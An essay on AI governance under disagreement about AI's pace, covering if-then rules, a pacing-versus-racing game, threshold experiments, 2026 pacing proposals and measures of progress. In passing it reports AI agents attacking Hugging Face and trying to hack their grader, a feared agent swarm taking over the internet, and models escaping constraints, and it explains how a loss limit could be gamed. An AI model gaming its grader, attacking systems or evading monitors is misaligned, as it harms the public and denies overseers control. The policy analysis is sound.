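Suppose that one attempt by a model has a 1% chance of finding a serious flaw in a bank's software, and that an attacker can afford only one attempt. If prices fall 13-fold each year, the attacker can afford 13 attempts after one year, with a 12% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. After two years, the attacker can afford 169 attempts, with an 82% chance. No model has become more capable, and the cheaper models may have needed too little training to reach the threshold.

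The exact rate is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by MIT researcher Neil Thompson and colleagues, puts the decline at 5-fold to 10-fold a year, which would give the attacker 25 to 100 attempts after two years. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the decline comes from investors' money rather than better technology. This matters for predicting future prices but makes little difference to an attacker who can buy at today's price. Another reader pointed out that finishing real work also involves retries, checking and a person's approval, and expected the cost of all this to fall much more slowly.

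### Rules that work at any pace

Lawmakers may be able to write rules for AI without forecasting how fast it will advance. Xavier proposes that governments design rules to remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. Xavier cites work by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, which concluded that current evidence can't rule out any of these futures. Several kinds of rule might meet this standard, but most still require people to agree on how to measure AI.

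Resilience policies depend least on agreement about how fast AI is advancing. They make society better able to withstand harm, for instance by preparing hospitals to treat patients when their computers fail. Narayanan and Kapoor want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic risks from AI. Preparing hospitals this way is useful even if AI stops improving, because they already suffer cyberattacks and power cuts. A government can start without any measure of what models can do. But the budget and the deadline depend on the pace of progress. Someone who expects slow progress would consider a ten-year plan to replace a health service's old software prudent, while someone who expects fast progress would think it far too late.

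Both sides can also easily support duties to publish information. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A lawmaker who expects fast progress gets some warning, and a skeptic can accept the duty because it costs companies fairly little. Legislators can pass such a law without agreeing on a measure of progress, but readers can compare companies' reports only if the companies measured the same things. Someone must also decide which companies have to report. The revenue test in SB 53 is easy to apply, but a small company with a dangerous model would escape the extra duties.

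Conditional rules, often called "if-then" rules, depend much more on measurement. Lawmakers agree in advance that stricter controls will start automatically if models show a certain ability or a certain kind of incident occurs. People who disagree about when that will happen can still agree on what to do if it does.

Suppose that, in the earlier table of costs, a conditional rule costs 12 under slow progress, when it never takes effect, and 45 under fast progress, when it starts a little late. It then has the lowest expected cost of the three options whenever the chance of fast progress is between about 4% and 78%. A lawmaker who puts that chance at 10% and one who puts it at 70% would disagree about whether to act now or wait, but both would prefer the conditional rule.

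This assumes that the test works. If it misses half the cases of fast progress, and society is then as exposed as if lawmakers had waited, the rule's expected loss under fast progress rises to 72.5. The rule is then the best option only if the probability of fast progress is between about 7% and 36%, and the lawmaker who puts it at 70% should again demand a strict rule now. METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was so imprecise that the company and the regulator could have disagreed about whether the model had reached a 16-hour threshold. They would also have had to agree on which success rate to use.

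The pace of progress matters again if companies need time to comply. Suppose lawmakers want safeguards in place before models reach a horizon of 1,000 hours, and companies need a year to prepare. The rule has to take effect at about 300 hours on the slower trend and 100 hours on the faster one. Lawmakers who can't agree on which trend to expect could choose 100 hours. If progress followed the slower trend, companies would have their safeguards ready about 11 months early, which may be tolerable if it ends the argument.

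The European Commission originally proposed that the rules for high-risk AI systems should start once the supporting standards were ready, with dates in 2027 and 2028 only as a backstop. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) reports that the Parliament and the Council adopted fixed dates instead. Companies can plan for a fixed date more easily than for a condition that officials will judge later. This experience is discouraging for laws that would take effect once a model has a dangerous ability, because that is harder to check than whether a standard exists.

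People can agree on a measure without agreeing on the reasons for it, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an "incompletely theorized agreement". Countries with very different philosophies adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way. Such agreements work well when the same action serves everyone's purposes, but less well when the purpose determines a number, as with the European threshold. France, Germany and the experts could all support revising it, but a government that wants to ease the burden on local companies may want a very different figure from a researcher who worries about dangerous abilities.

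Regular reviews limit how wrong any number can become. Xavier suggests reviewing the rules every quarter or half-year, though nobody has tested the proposed framework. On the faster trend, the time horizon grows about 1.8-fold in a quarter and tenfold in the year between California's reports. But reviewers who have no agreed measure may repeat the original argument, and the outcome then depends on what the law provides for in a deadlock. In California the definitions stay as they are unless the legislature changes them, so a deadlock keeps the threshold at 10^26. Lawmakers could change which side a deadlock favors by making a threshold expire after two years, or tighten automatically, unless they vote to keep it.

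## What disagreement does to agreements between companies and states

A legislature can pass a law over the objections of members who expect slow AI progress, and the law binds everyone. Rival companies and sovereign states mostly can't bind each other by vote. If they want to slow AI development together, each has to decide to hold back, and its decision depends on what it expects the others to do as well as on how dangerous it thinks AI is.

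### A game of pacing and racing

Suppose two AI developers must each choose between racing and pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast they develop more capable AI. Each developer gets these invented payoffs:

| | The other paces | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race, if danger is near | 3 | 3 |
| Race, if danger is far off | 5 | 5 |

If danger is near, two developers both do best when both slow down, but if it is far off, they do best when both race. A developer that slows down alone gains nothing, because it falls behind without making the world safer.

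Let q be the probability that a developer gives to danger being near, and r its confidence that the other will pace. Pacing is worth 4r on average, and racing is worth 3q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 2q. The developer should therefore pace only if

r ≥ (5 − 2q) / 4

At a q of 0.9, it needs to be at least 80% confident that the other will pace, and at 0.6 it needs to be 95% confident. Below 0.5, it should race whatever it expects the other to do.

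Two developers may both race even if they agree about the danger. Suppose both put q at 0.9, but each sees a 30% chance that the other thinks danger is far off and will race. Each is then at most 70% confident that the other will pace, so both race and expect a payoff of 3.2 instead of 4. They lose out because each is wrong about what the other believes about AI. Common knowledge of their agreement, in which each knows that they agree, knows that the other knows it, and so on, would correct the mistake.

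Even then, pacing is not guaranteed. If each developer expects the other to race, each expects to get 3 from racing and 0 from pacing, even if both fully understand the danger. They also need a reason to expect restraint from each other, such as a joint public promise.

Unlike the players in this game, real developers are unequal and number more than two. They can also slow down partially, and they choose again every month, so they can respond when a rival speeds up. The most important simplification is that racing has the same payoff whatever the other developer does. In reality, a company that races while its rival paces may take the rival's customers. If racing alone had a payoff of 6 when danger is near, each developer would gain by racing whatever the other did, even though both would prefer to pace together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the comparison Axios makes in *AI labs face prisoner's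 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Shared beliefs can't solve a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once, so the players need some way to detect and punish cheating.

Penalties can also offset the effects of disagreement. If racing carries a fine of 2 in the original game, a developer with a q of 0.6 needs only 45% confidence that the other will pace, and a skeptic with a q of 0.1, who would never pace without the fine, needs 70%.

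### Why one more confirmation may not help

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that people can come very close to common knowledge and still fail to act together. His example, the electronic mail game, gives the same result with the pacing payoffs.

Suppose danger is slightly more likely to be far off than near, and only company A finds out which. If the danger is near, A's computer emails a warning to company B. B's computer automatically confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

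If B receives nothing, it concludes that danger is probably far off and races. If A sends a warning and hears nothing back, either the warning got lost, which had a 1% chance, or B's confirmation did, which had a 0.99% chance. A therefore thinks it slightly more likely than not that B never got the warning and will race. A knows that danger is near, but it would pace only if it were 75% confident that B would too, so A also races.

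Now suppose B received the warning and confirmed it but heard nothing back. B's confirmation probably got lost, in which case A is in the position just described and will race. So B should race too. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages, though an exchange would average 100 messages. Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022), in *Rubinstein's Proof*, get the same result with different payoffs for any nonzero chance that a message is lost. *Faulty Communication* extends the result to more than two players and to more realistic timing.

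Real executives probably wouldn't behave like this. After fifty confirmations, most people would act, and if each company thinks the other is likely to do so, pacing becomes the better choice. The proof works only if each company is certain that the other will follow the whole chain of reasoning, and certain that the other is certain of this.

Communicating through a mediator can also solve the problem. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players in the same way, so neither is always waiting for the other's reply. Suppose a government sends both companies the same warning, and each copy has a 5% chance of getting lost. A company that receives it is 95% sure that the other did too, well above the 75% it needs. A joint briefing can therefore work better than a long exchange of private messages. But rivals usually doubt each other's sincerity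 rather than whether their messages arrive, and more reliable delivery can't fix that.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

The pacing game has only two possibilities, near and far. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how groups behave when they must avoid a dangerous threshold whose exact position may be unknown. Climate change inspired their experiments, but they didn't tell the participants that.

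*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment in which 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played a game in groups of ten. The players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. Each player could then buy up to ten poker chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each player in the group €0.05, but if the group bought too few in total, each player lost €15.

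In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, groups that knew they needed 150 chips to avoid a loss succeeded in 18 of 20 games. In each of the two failures, a single player had contributed far less than promised. Other groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely, and all 20 of them suffered the loss. They proposed higher targets than the first groups but contributed only about half as many chips. Making the size of the loss uncertain, rather than the threshold, had no significant effect.

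The payoffs explain most of this. With a range of 100 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most a percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the ordinary payment, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so each player wants someone else to buy it. When the threshold is known and the others have each given 15 chips, a player who gives less causes a €15 loss. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writes that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement".

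*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) predicts from theory that cooperation will fail once the range is wider than 15.8 chips. Results from 500 students, with ten groups in each row, fit the prediction well.

| Possible thresholds | Groups that bought enough chips to be safe | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
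|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

These groups played only once, but companies and states can watch one another over time. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people instead played a ten-round game in groups of six. The threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it lay between $108 and $132, and others that it lay between $84 and $156. The narrower range increased cooperation, though not reliably, and the wider range did not. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

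These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that a common forecast will make AI developers slow down. Groups facing the range of 100 to 200 failed despite complete agreement, since every player had the same correct information about the odds. A joint statement by all AI companies that danger will begin at some point between 2027 and 2050 might fail in the same way. Precision mattered in the experiments, and no AI forecast is nearly as precise as the information the successful groups had.

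The comparison with AI has limits. The experiments are only indirect evidence about what disagreement does, because nobody in them disagreed about the odds. The players were students with small sums at stake, and someone who contributed nothing saved money but didn't take over anyone else's market. The group's total contribution decided the outcome, whereas one reckless AI developer might cause a catastrophe however careful the rest were. If each of ten developers had a 98% chance of keeping its promise, and the chances were independent, all ten would keep theirs only 82% of the time. The danger from AI could also increase gradually, with no single threshold.

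Barrett and Dannenberg suggest relying less on fear of the threshold and more on the design of the treaty. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay out. A country that would lose more from those restrictions than it would gain by staying out has a reason to join, even if it doubts the science. The fine in the pacing game has the same effect.

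### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies called for pacing without agreeing on when danger begins. Their open letter, which had 1,324 signers according to Willison (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by SmarterX). The tools would be for slowing development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), so someone who expected danger in 2027 could sign alongside someone who expected it in 2040. OpenAI's supporting statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also puts the need to slow down "at some point in the future".

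The letter *Pacing the Frontier* showed each company that many people at its rivals would like to slow down together. The signers said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". But employees can't commit their employers, so the letter was weak evidence of what any company would do.

On September 12, Anthropic's head went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the danger shown by OpenAI's agents, which had attacked Hugging Face and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

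Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI has since done the same. In the pacing game, evaluators could make each company more confident that its rival is pacing, but only if the company learns what they found at the rival. METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic shows that companies may not learn this.

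*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days and postponed the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports the delay.

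The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days shows how much a company's willingness to wait can depend on its rivals. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 9% in 14 days, 46% in 60 days and 77% in 90 days. A company that waited alone could fall behind by roughly that much with each new model, but probably by less, because it could keep working with its previous model.

The delay is stronger evidence of Anthropic's intentions than the essays, because delays usually cost money. But Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. If investors reward a company for slowing down, the slowdown tells rivals less about its intentions.

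### What divided the companies

The heads of the largest AI companies had taken sides in September. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, collected their responses.

| Executive | Position |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | For pacing, which will be "well worth this cost" |
| Elon Musk, xAI | For it, and wants competitors to test one another's models |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | For it, and wants a standards body, probably funded by the industry |
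| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | For it, provided that a handful of organizations don't control it |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Against a coordinated slowdown, because each company can make its own models safe |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Against it, because market forces are enough |

None of these positions, as Huamani reports them, rests on a belief that AI is advancing slowly. Zuckerberg disagrees with Amodei about incentives. He argues that every company already has good reason to move only as fast as is safe, in which case there is no dilemma to solve. Not everyone at Meta seems to share this view, since the chief scientist of its superintelligence laboratory signed the July letter. Huang's argument is similar, though Nvidia also sells the chips that companies use to race. Nadella's condition is about who should hold power, which better forecasts of AI progress wouldn't settle.

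Critics also doubted Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Whether a slowdown serves Anthropic's interests depends on which companies it slows. If every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. But a wait that applies only to much stronger models would bind the leader first. If Anthropic were three months ahead and had to wait 90 days while its nearest rival did not, it could lose most of its lead.

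The AI Futures Project agrees with Amodei that AI is advancing very fast, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slowdown. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A country six months ahead of its rivals can slow down by about six months in total before it loses its lead, so a longer slowdown depends more on China. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If negotiations failed, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

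### Washington and Beijing

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, disagrees with Amodei about both the danger and how to address it. He said the fears are "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down themselves and favored product liability over a system of government approval (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He also suspects the companies' motives, and called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would use the rules for their own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

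Some of the plan's details count against that charge. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that complying with the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would probably ask for the opposite. Still, large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones, so the charge would be stronger if lawmakers extended the rules beyond frontier developers.

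Sacks's remedy, liability, could work like the fine in the pacing game, since a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to be careful whatever its rivals do. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability is weakest against the largest disasters, including the one Amodei described.

Trump's statements about the dangers of AI changed over the autumn, but he remained concerned about China. In September, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. The Associated Press reported that month that he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". The White House then agreed on voluntary commitments with AI companies. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) reports that in early November Trump didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China.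 Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on November 19 he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

Someone who thinks that winning at AI decides everything already considers AI important, so convincing Trump that it is advancing faster could make him less willing to slow down. Trump's changes of tone also matter for any deal with China, because a government that can't predict what he will say next month can hardly be 80% confident that he will keep a promise to pace AI development.

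China's first response was mainly about trust. Amodei had written in September that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* had already used the latter phrase for an earlier essay, in which Amodei proposed tighter controls on chip exports and a coalition of democracies to deny adversaries access to its supply chains. In November, Amodei still supported both safety talks with China and "holding the line" on export controls. A Chinese official could fully believe the warnings about the danger and still see the proposal as an attempt to keep China behind.

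Two months after the "Cold War" remarks, the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, whose view of the danger was close to Amodei's. It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay suggests that disbelief in the danger is not the main obstacle on the Chinese side, although it is not government policy.

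Different values can keep the United States and China from reaching an agreement even when people agree on the probabilities. Suppose two American officials both think that racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that slowing down removes this risk but creates a 30% chance of a Chinese lead. An official who considers a Chinese lead half as bad as a catastrophe should favor racing, because a 30% chance of something half as bad is worse than a 10% chance of catastrophe. An official who considers it a tenth as bad should favor slowing down.

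### Whether agreement would make the race worse

A shared belief in fast progress could push companies and states to race, rather than toward the restraint assumed so far. If AI will soon speed up its own development, a lead of a few months might become a permanent advantage, which would give a government that had treated AI as an ordinary technology a new reason to invest heavily in it. Disagreement about the pace of progress may therefore be keeping some powerful players out of the race.

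Several people already cite fast AI progress as a reason to race. Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028 and urged policymakers to secure the American lead now, because the opportunity might not last. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a widespread belief among American policymakers and think tanks that whoever first builds something like human-level general AI wins. Amodei told ChinaTalk that two evenly matched powers would find it rational to keep advancing the technology "absent very strong evidence of danger".

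In the pacing game, evidence of fast progress can fail to help. If it convinces both developers that danger is more likely to be near, raising q from 0.6 to 0.9, the confidence each needs that the other will pace falls from 95% to 80%. But if the same evidence also adds 0.6 to the value of racing, because being first now seems more important, the required confidence returns to 95%. If it adds more than 0.8, neither developer should pace, even if certain that the other would.

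One reply is that convincing the remaining skeptics might add more support for safety rules than for racing, because the people who direct the race already believe AI is advancing fast. Five companies planned to spend up to $828 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. This argument is more persuasive about companies than about governments, which could still spend far more than they do.

A better reply is that being first is worth little to a country that loses control of what it has built. Amodei allows for this in his condition of very strong evidence of danger. Critics add that hostile language can create the race it warns about. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* faults Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another and lead to an arms race.

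The nuclear arms race gives some support to both sides. In TechRadar's article, the security expert John Strand recalls that the consequences eventually became serious enough for rival powers to start talking about limits. But by then those powers had agreed for years about how powerful the weapons were, and had kept building them.

Evidence of fast progress is therefore most likely to encourage restraint when it comes with evidence that developers may lose control. The United States and China have taken a small step toward sharing evidence of that risk. In September 2026, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to the footnotes of Amodei's second essay.

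## Ways to build a common assessment of AI progress

To slow down together before an incident happens, rivals would need a shared view of how capable their models are and how fast those models are improving. They would also have to trust that view enough to act on it when it went against their interests. A hotline wouldn't give them this view, because it carries news of incidents that have already happened.

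A common assessment of AI progress needs five things, and no existing effort has all of them. Its evidence has to be recent, because on the faster trend, time horizons grow tenfold in a year. It has to cover unreleased models, because companies use them to build the next ones. The people who produce it must be independent of the companies they assess. The parties have to agree on the measure before they know the result, or whoever dislikes the result will attack the method. And all the parties must accept the assessment publicly, so that each knows the others have accepted it too.

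### Scientific panels

The *International AI Safety Report* has the broadest backing of any attempt so far at a common assessment. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, leads more than 30 writers. Outside specialists read the early drafts, and then an advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society comment on a combined draft. Over 30 countries and international organizations nominated the panel's members, but the panel gives only technical feedback. The writers decide what to change, and they make no policy recommendations.

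The International AI Safety Report has contributors who disagree about a great deal. The writing group includes both Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI research could enter a runaway feedback loop, and Sayash Kapoor, who considers AI a normal technology, so it is hard to dismiss the report as the work of one camp. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the reviewers, but commenting on a draft doesn't require a company to reveal what its unreleased models can do. Bengio and colleagues describe the report as a synthesis of existing research, so it can be only as current as that research.

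The schedule adds to the delay. Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, a year before it came out. The first edition, from January 2025, treated reasoning models as a recent development with uncertain implications. Within months, millions of people were using them daily, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl point out in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. In the same period, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%. The team therefore began publishing shorter "Key Updates" between editions. These updates use more recent evidence, but they don't give the writers more access to unreleased models.

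The United States signed the Bletchley Declaration but did not back the 2026 edition. It is missing from the list of countries that nominated advisers, which includes China. The report probably lost little expertise, since American researchers and companies still contributed. But it became less useful as common ground between Washington and Beijing, because an American negotiator has no reason to feel bound by it. A country can also stop accepting such a report when its government changes. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) contrasts two American vice presidents at the international AI summits. In 2023 Kamala Harris wanted to address the full range of AI risks, and in 2025 J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety.

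The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws its authority from a body to which nearly every country belongs. The General Assembly resolution that created it in August 2025 provides for 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and report once a year. The panel also has a wider subject than the Safety Report, which now covers only risks at the frontier, partly to complement the panel, and has dropped topics such as bias, privacy and copyright. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had recommended a similar division, with a UN process for legitimacy and a separate expert report that could be faster and more technical. It warned that putting one organization in charge of both could make the expert report slower and less focused. But a UN process doesn't guarantee American support either. Bommasani thought the panel's role might be in jeopardy after President Trump's remarks at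 the UN in September 2025.

Both bodies were influenced by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988. The IPCC produced six full assessments in its first 37 years, or about one every six years. If AI reports came out at that rate, the one before this year's would have described AI before ChatGPT existed.

The IPCC's approval procedure gives it authority but also makes it slow. Governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line, and the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science. Once governments have endorsed the text, they are not supposed to reopen it in climate negotiations. Each government therefore knows that the others have accepted the same sentences, which is close to common knowledge. The AI Safety Report is faster because its writers have full discretion, but governments can more easily ignore it.

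An assessment could be both fast and authoritative if governments approved the method once, line by line, and let the figures change without further approval. Many countries treat inflation this way, in that politicians may argue about how to define the index but don't vote on each month's number.

Critics disagree about the direction in which seeking consensus biases an assessment. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* repeats complaints that the IPCC emphasizes risks and pushes skeptics aside. The institute campaigns against regulation, but its worry about pressure to conform is reasonable. Bommasani cites the opposite criticism, that the IPCC plays down extreme outcomes because it concentrates on the expected ones, which scientists can agree on.

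Suppose six members of a ten-person panel put the chance of a disaster at 1%, and four put it at 30%. The median is 1% and the average is 12.6%, but nobody on the panel believes 12.6%. Calling the disaster "unlikely" would fit every estimate but hide the disagreement. Publishing all ten estimates would reveal it with little effort. The IPCC partly addresses this problem by using standard terms for likelihood and leaving room to describe competing interpretations.

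### Evaluators inside companies

Embedded evaluators, unlike panels, can see unreleased models. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access like that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic gave them equipment and desks. Anthropic works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. It wants evaluators to be expert in testing frontier models, to own no shares in the company, and not to depend on it for money or operations.

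Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in the report on its pace of progress, but the terms left METR free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk. METR could also say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. The terms were looser for METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several companies. Any company could withdraw at any point, and METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

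Outside review has already caught mistakes that readers could not have found. Anthropic's February risk report concluded that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it, because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but its own tests and other later evidence supported it. METR also criticized the August report, in which Anthropic put its speedup at less than 2. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

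In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would bar many of METR's people from doing this work. Anthropic can also take back any power METR has over it. When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

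METR's published criticism is evidence that it isn't too friendly to object, but it doesn't give METR any authority. The law that Amodei outlined in November would fix that by requiring companies to host evaluators. The social ties would remain, and the redactions make them matter more, because a rival who sees only the conclusion has to trust the evaluator. A Chinese company would probably not stake its future on the word of Americans who share a building with its competitors' staff. Two rivals could each choose the team that inspects the other, with each team bound to secrecy about everything except the agreed measures, but no company has yet offered such terms.

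### The auditors in the White House accord

On September 29, six companies promised another kind of outside check by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and note that the commitments are voluntary. The accord describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, critically summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

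The accord now gives the companies until December 31 to hire outside auditors and sets dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards. That order is manageable if the standards are specific, but if they are vague, each company could hire an auditor who reads them generously.

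Even good audits may provide little information about how fast AI is advancing. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its own procedures without learning whether its newest model is twice as capable as the last. For the accord to support a common assessment, the January standards would have to include a measure of progress that all six companies report in the same way, and even then the assessment would cover only American companies.

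### Measures agreed in advance

A writer who helped lead a session on safe AI at this year's international talks in Geneva complained in Tech Policy Press that policymakers lack verified measurements. The writer compared this to regulating road safety without speed limits, crash tests or an agreed definition of a car.

In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki offered a possible basis for a common assessment when he published his company's pretraining loss, the average error a model makes when it predicts text. He proposed that developers set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as admitting that the figures help competitors, though he thought publishing them was worth it. On December 4, Anthropic's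 chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied by publishing his own company's curve. Two rivals had thus released the same kind of internal figure within weeks of each other, which panels and auditors had not achieved.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit if used alone. According to a summary of his article by the Japanese site oaoage, loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, a company can change the number by adjusting its training or the format of the test, and a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Kaplan wants to share data with OpenAI and others and to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

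Some of the problems with loss have technical solutions. Loss is averaged over the pieces of text a model reads, and each company divides text differently. If one company's method produces 10% fewer pieces, an average loss of 0.90 becomes 1.00, even though the model predicts the text equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build one test text for all companies.

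Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every Z in the test, so its loss is infinite. Auditors would notice that at once, but a company could instead make its model give a probability of 10^-20 to one piece of text in every thousand. Each such piece would have a loss of about 46, which would raise the average by about 0.045. That would more than hide the improvement of 0.028 between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and users might never notice. Auditors would need access to the training code and data to catch it.

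Lifting a limit can also cause a sudden jump in progress. If training methods improve threefold during a year-long limit, companies can then advance as much as if their computing power had tripled. Larsen and colleagues accept this and still favor the limit, because it gains time now and companies could relax it gradually. They would like it more if it also restricted research into better training methods.

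In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed three other measures: how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic expects outside evaluators to monitor such figures. Yet during METR's stay, Anthropic dropped the check on how it divides its computing power, so a company can evidently endorse a measure before it is ready to let outsiders verify it.

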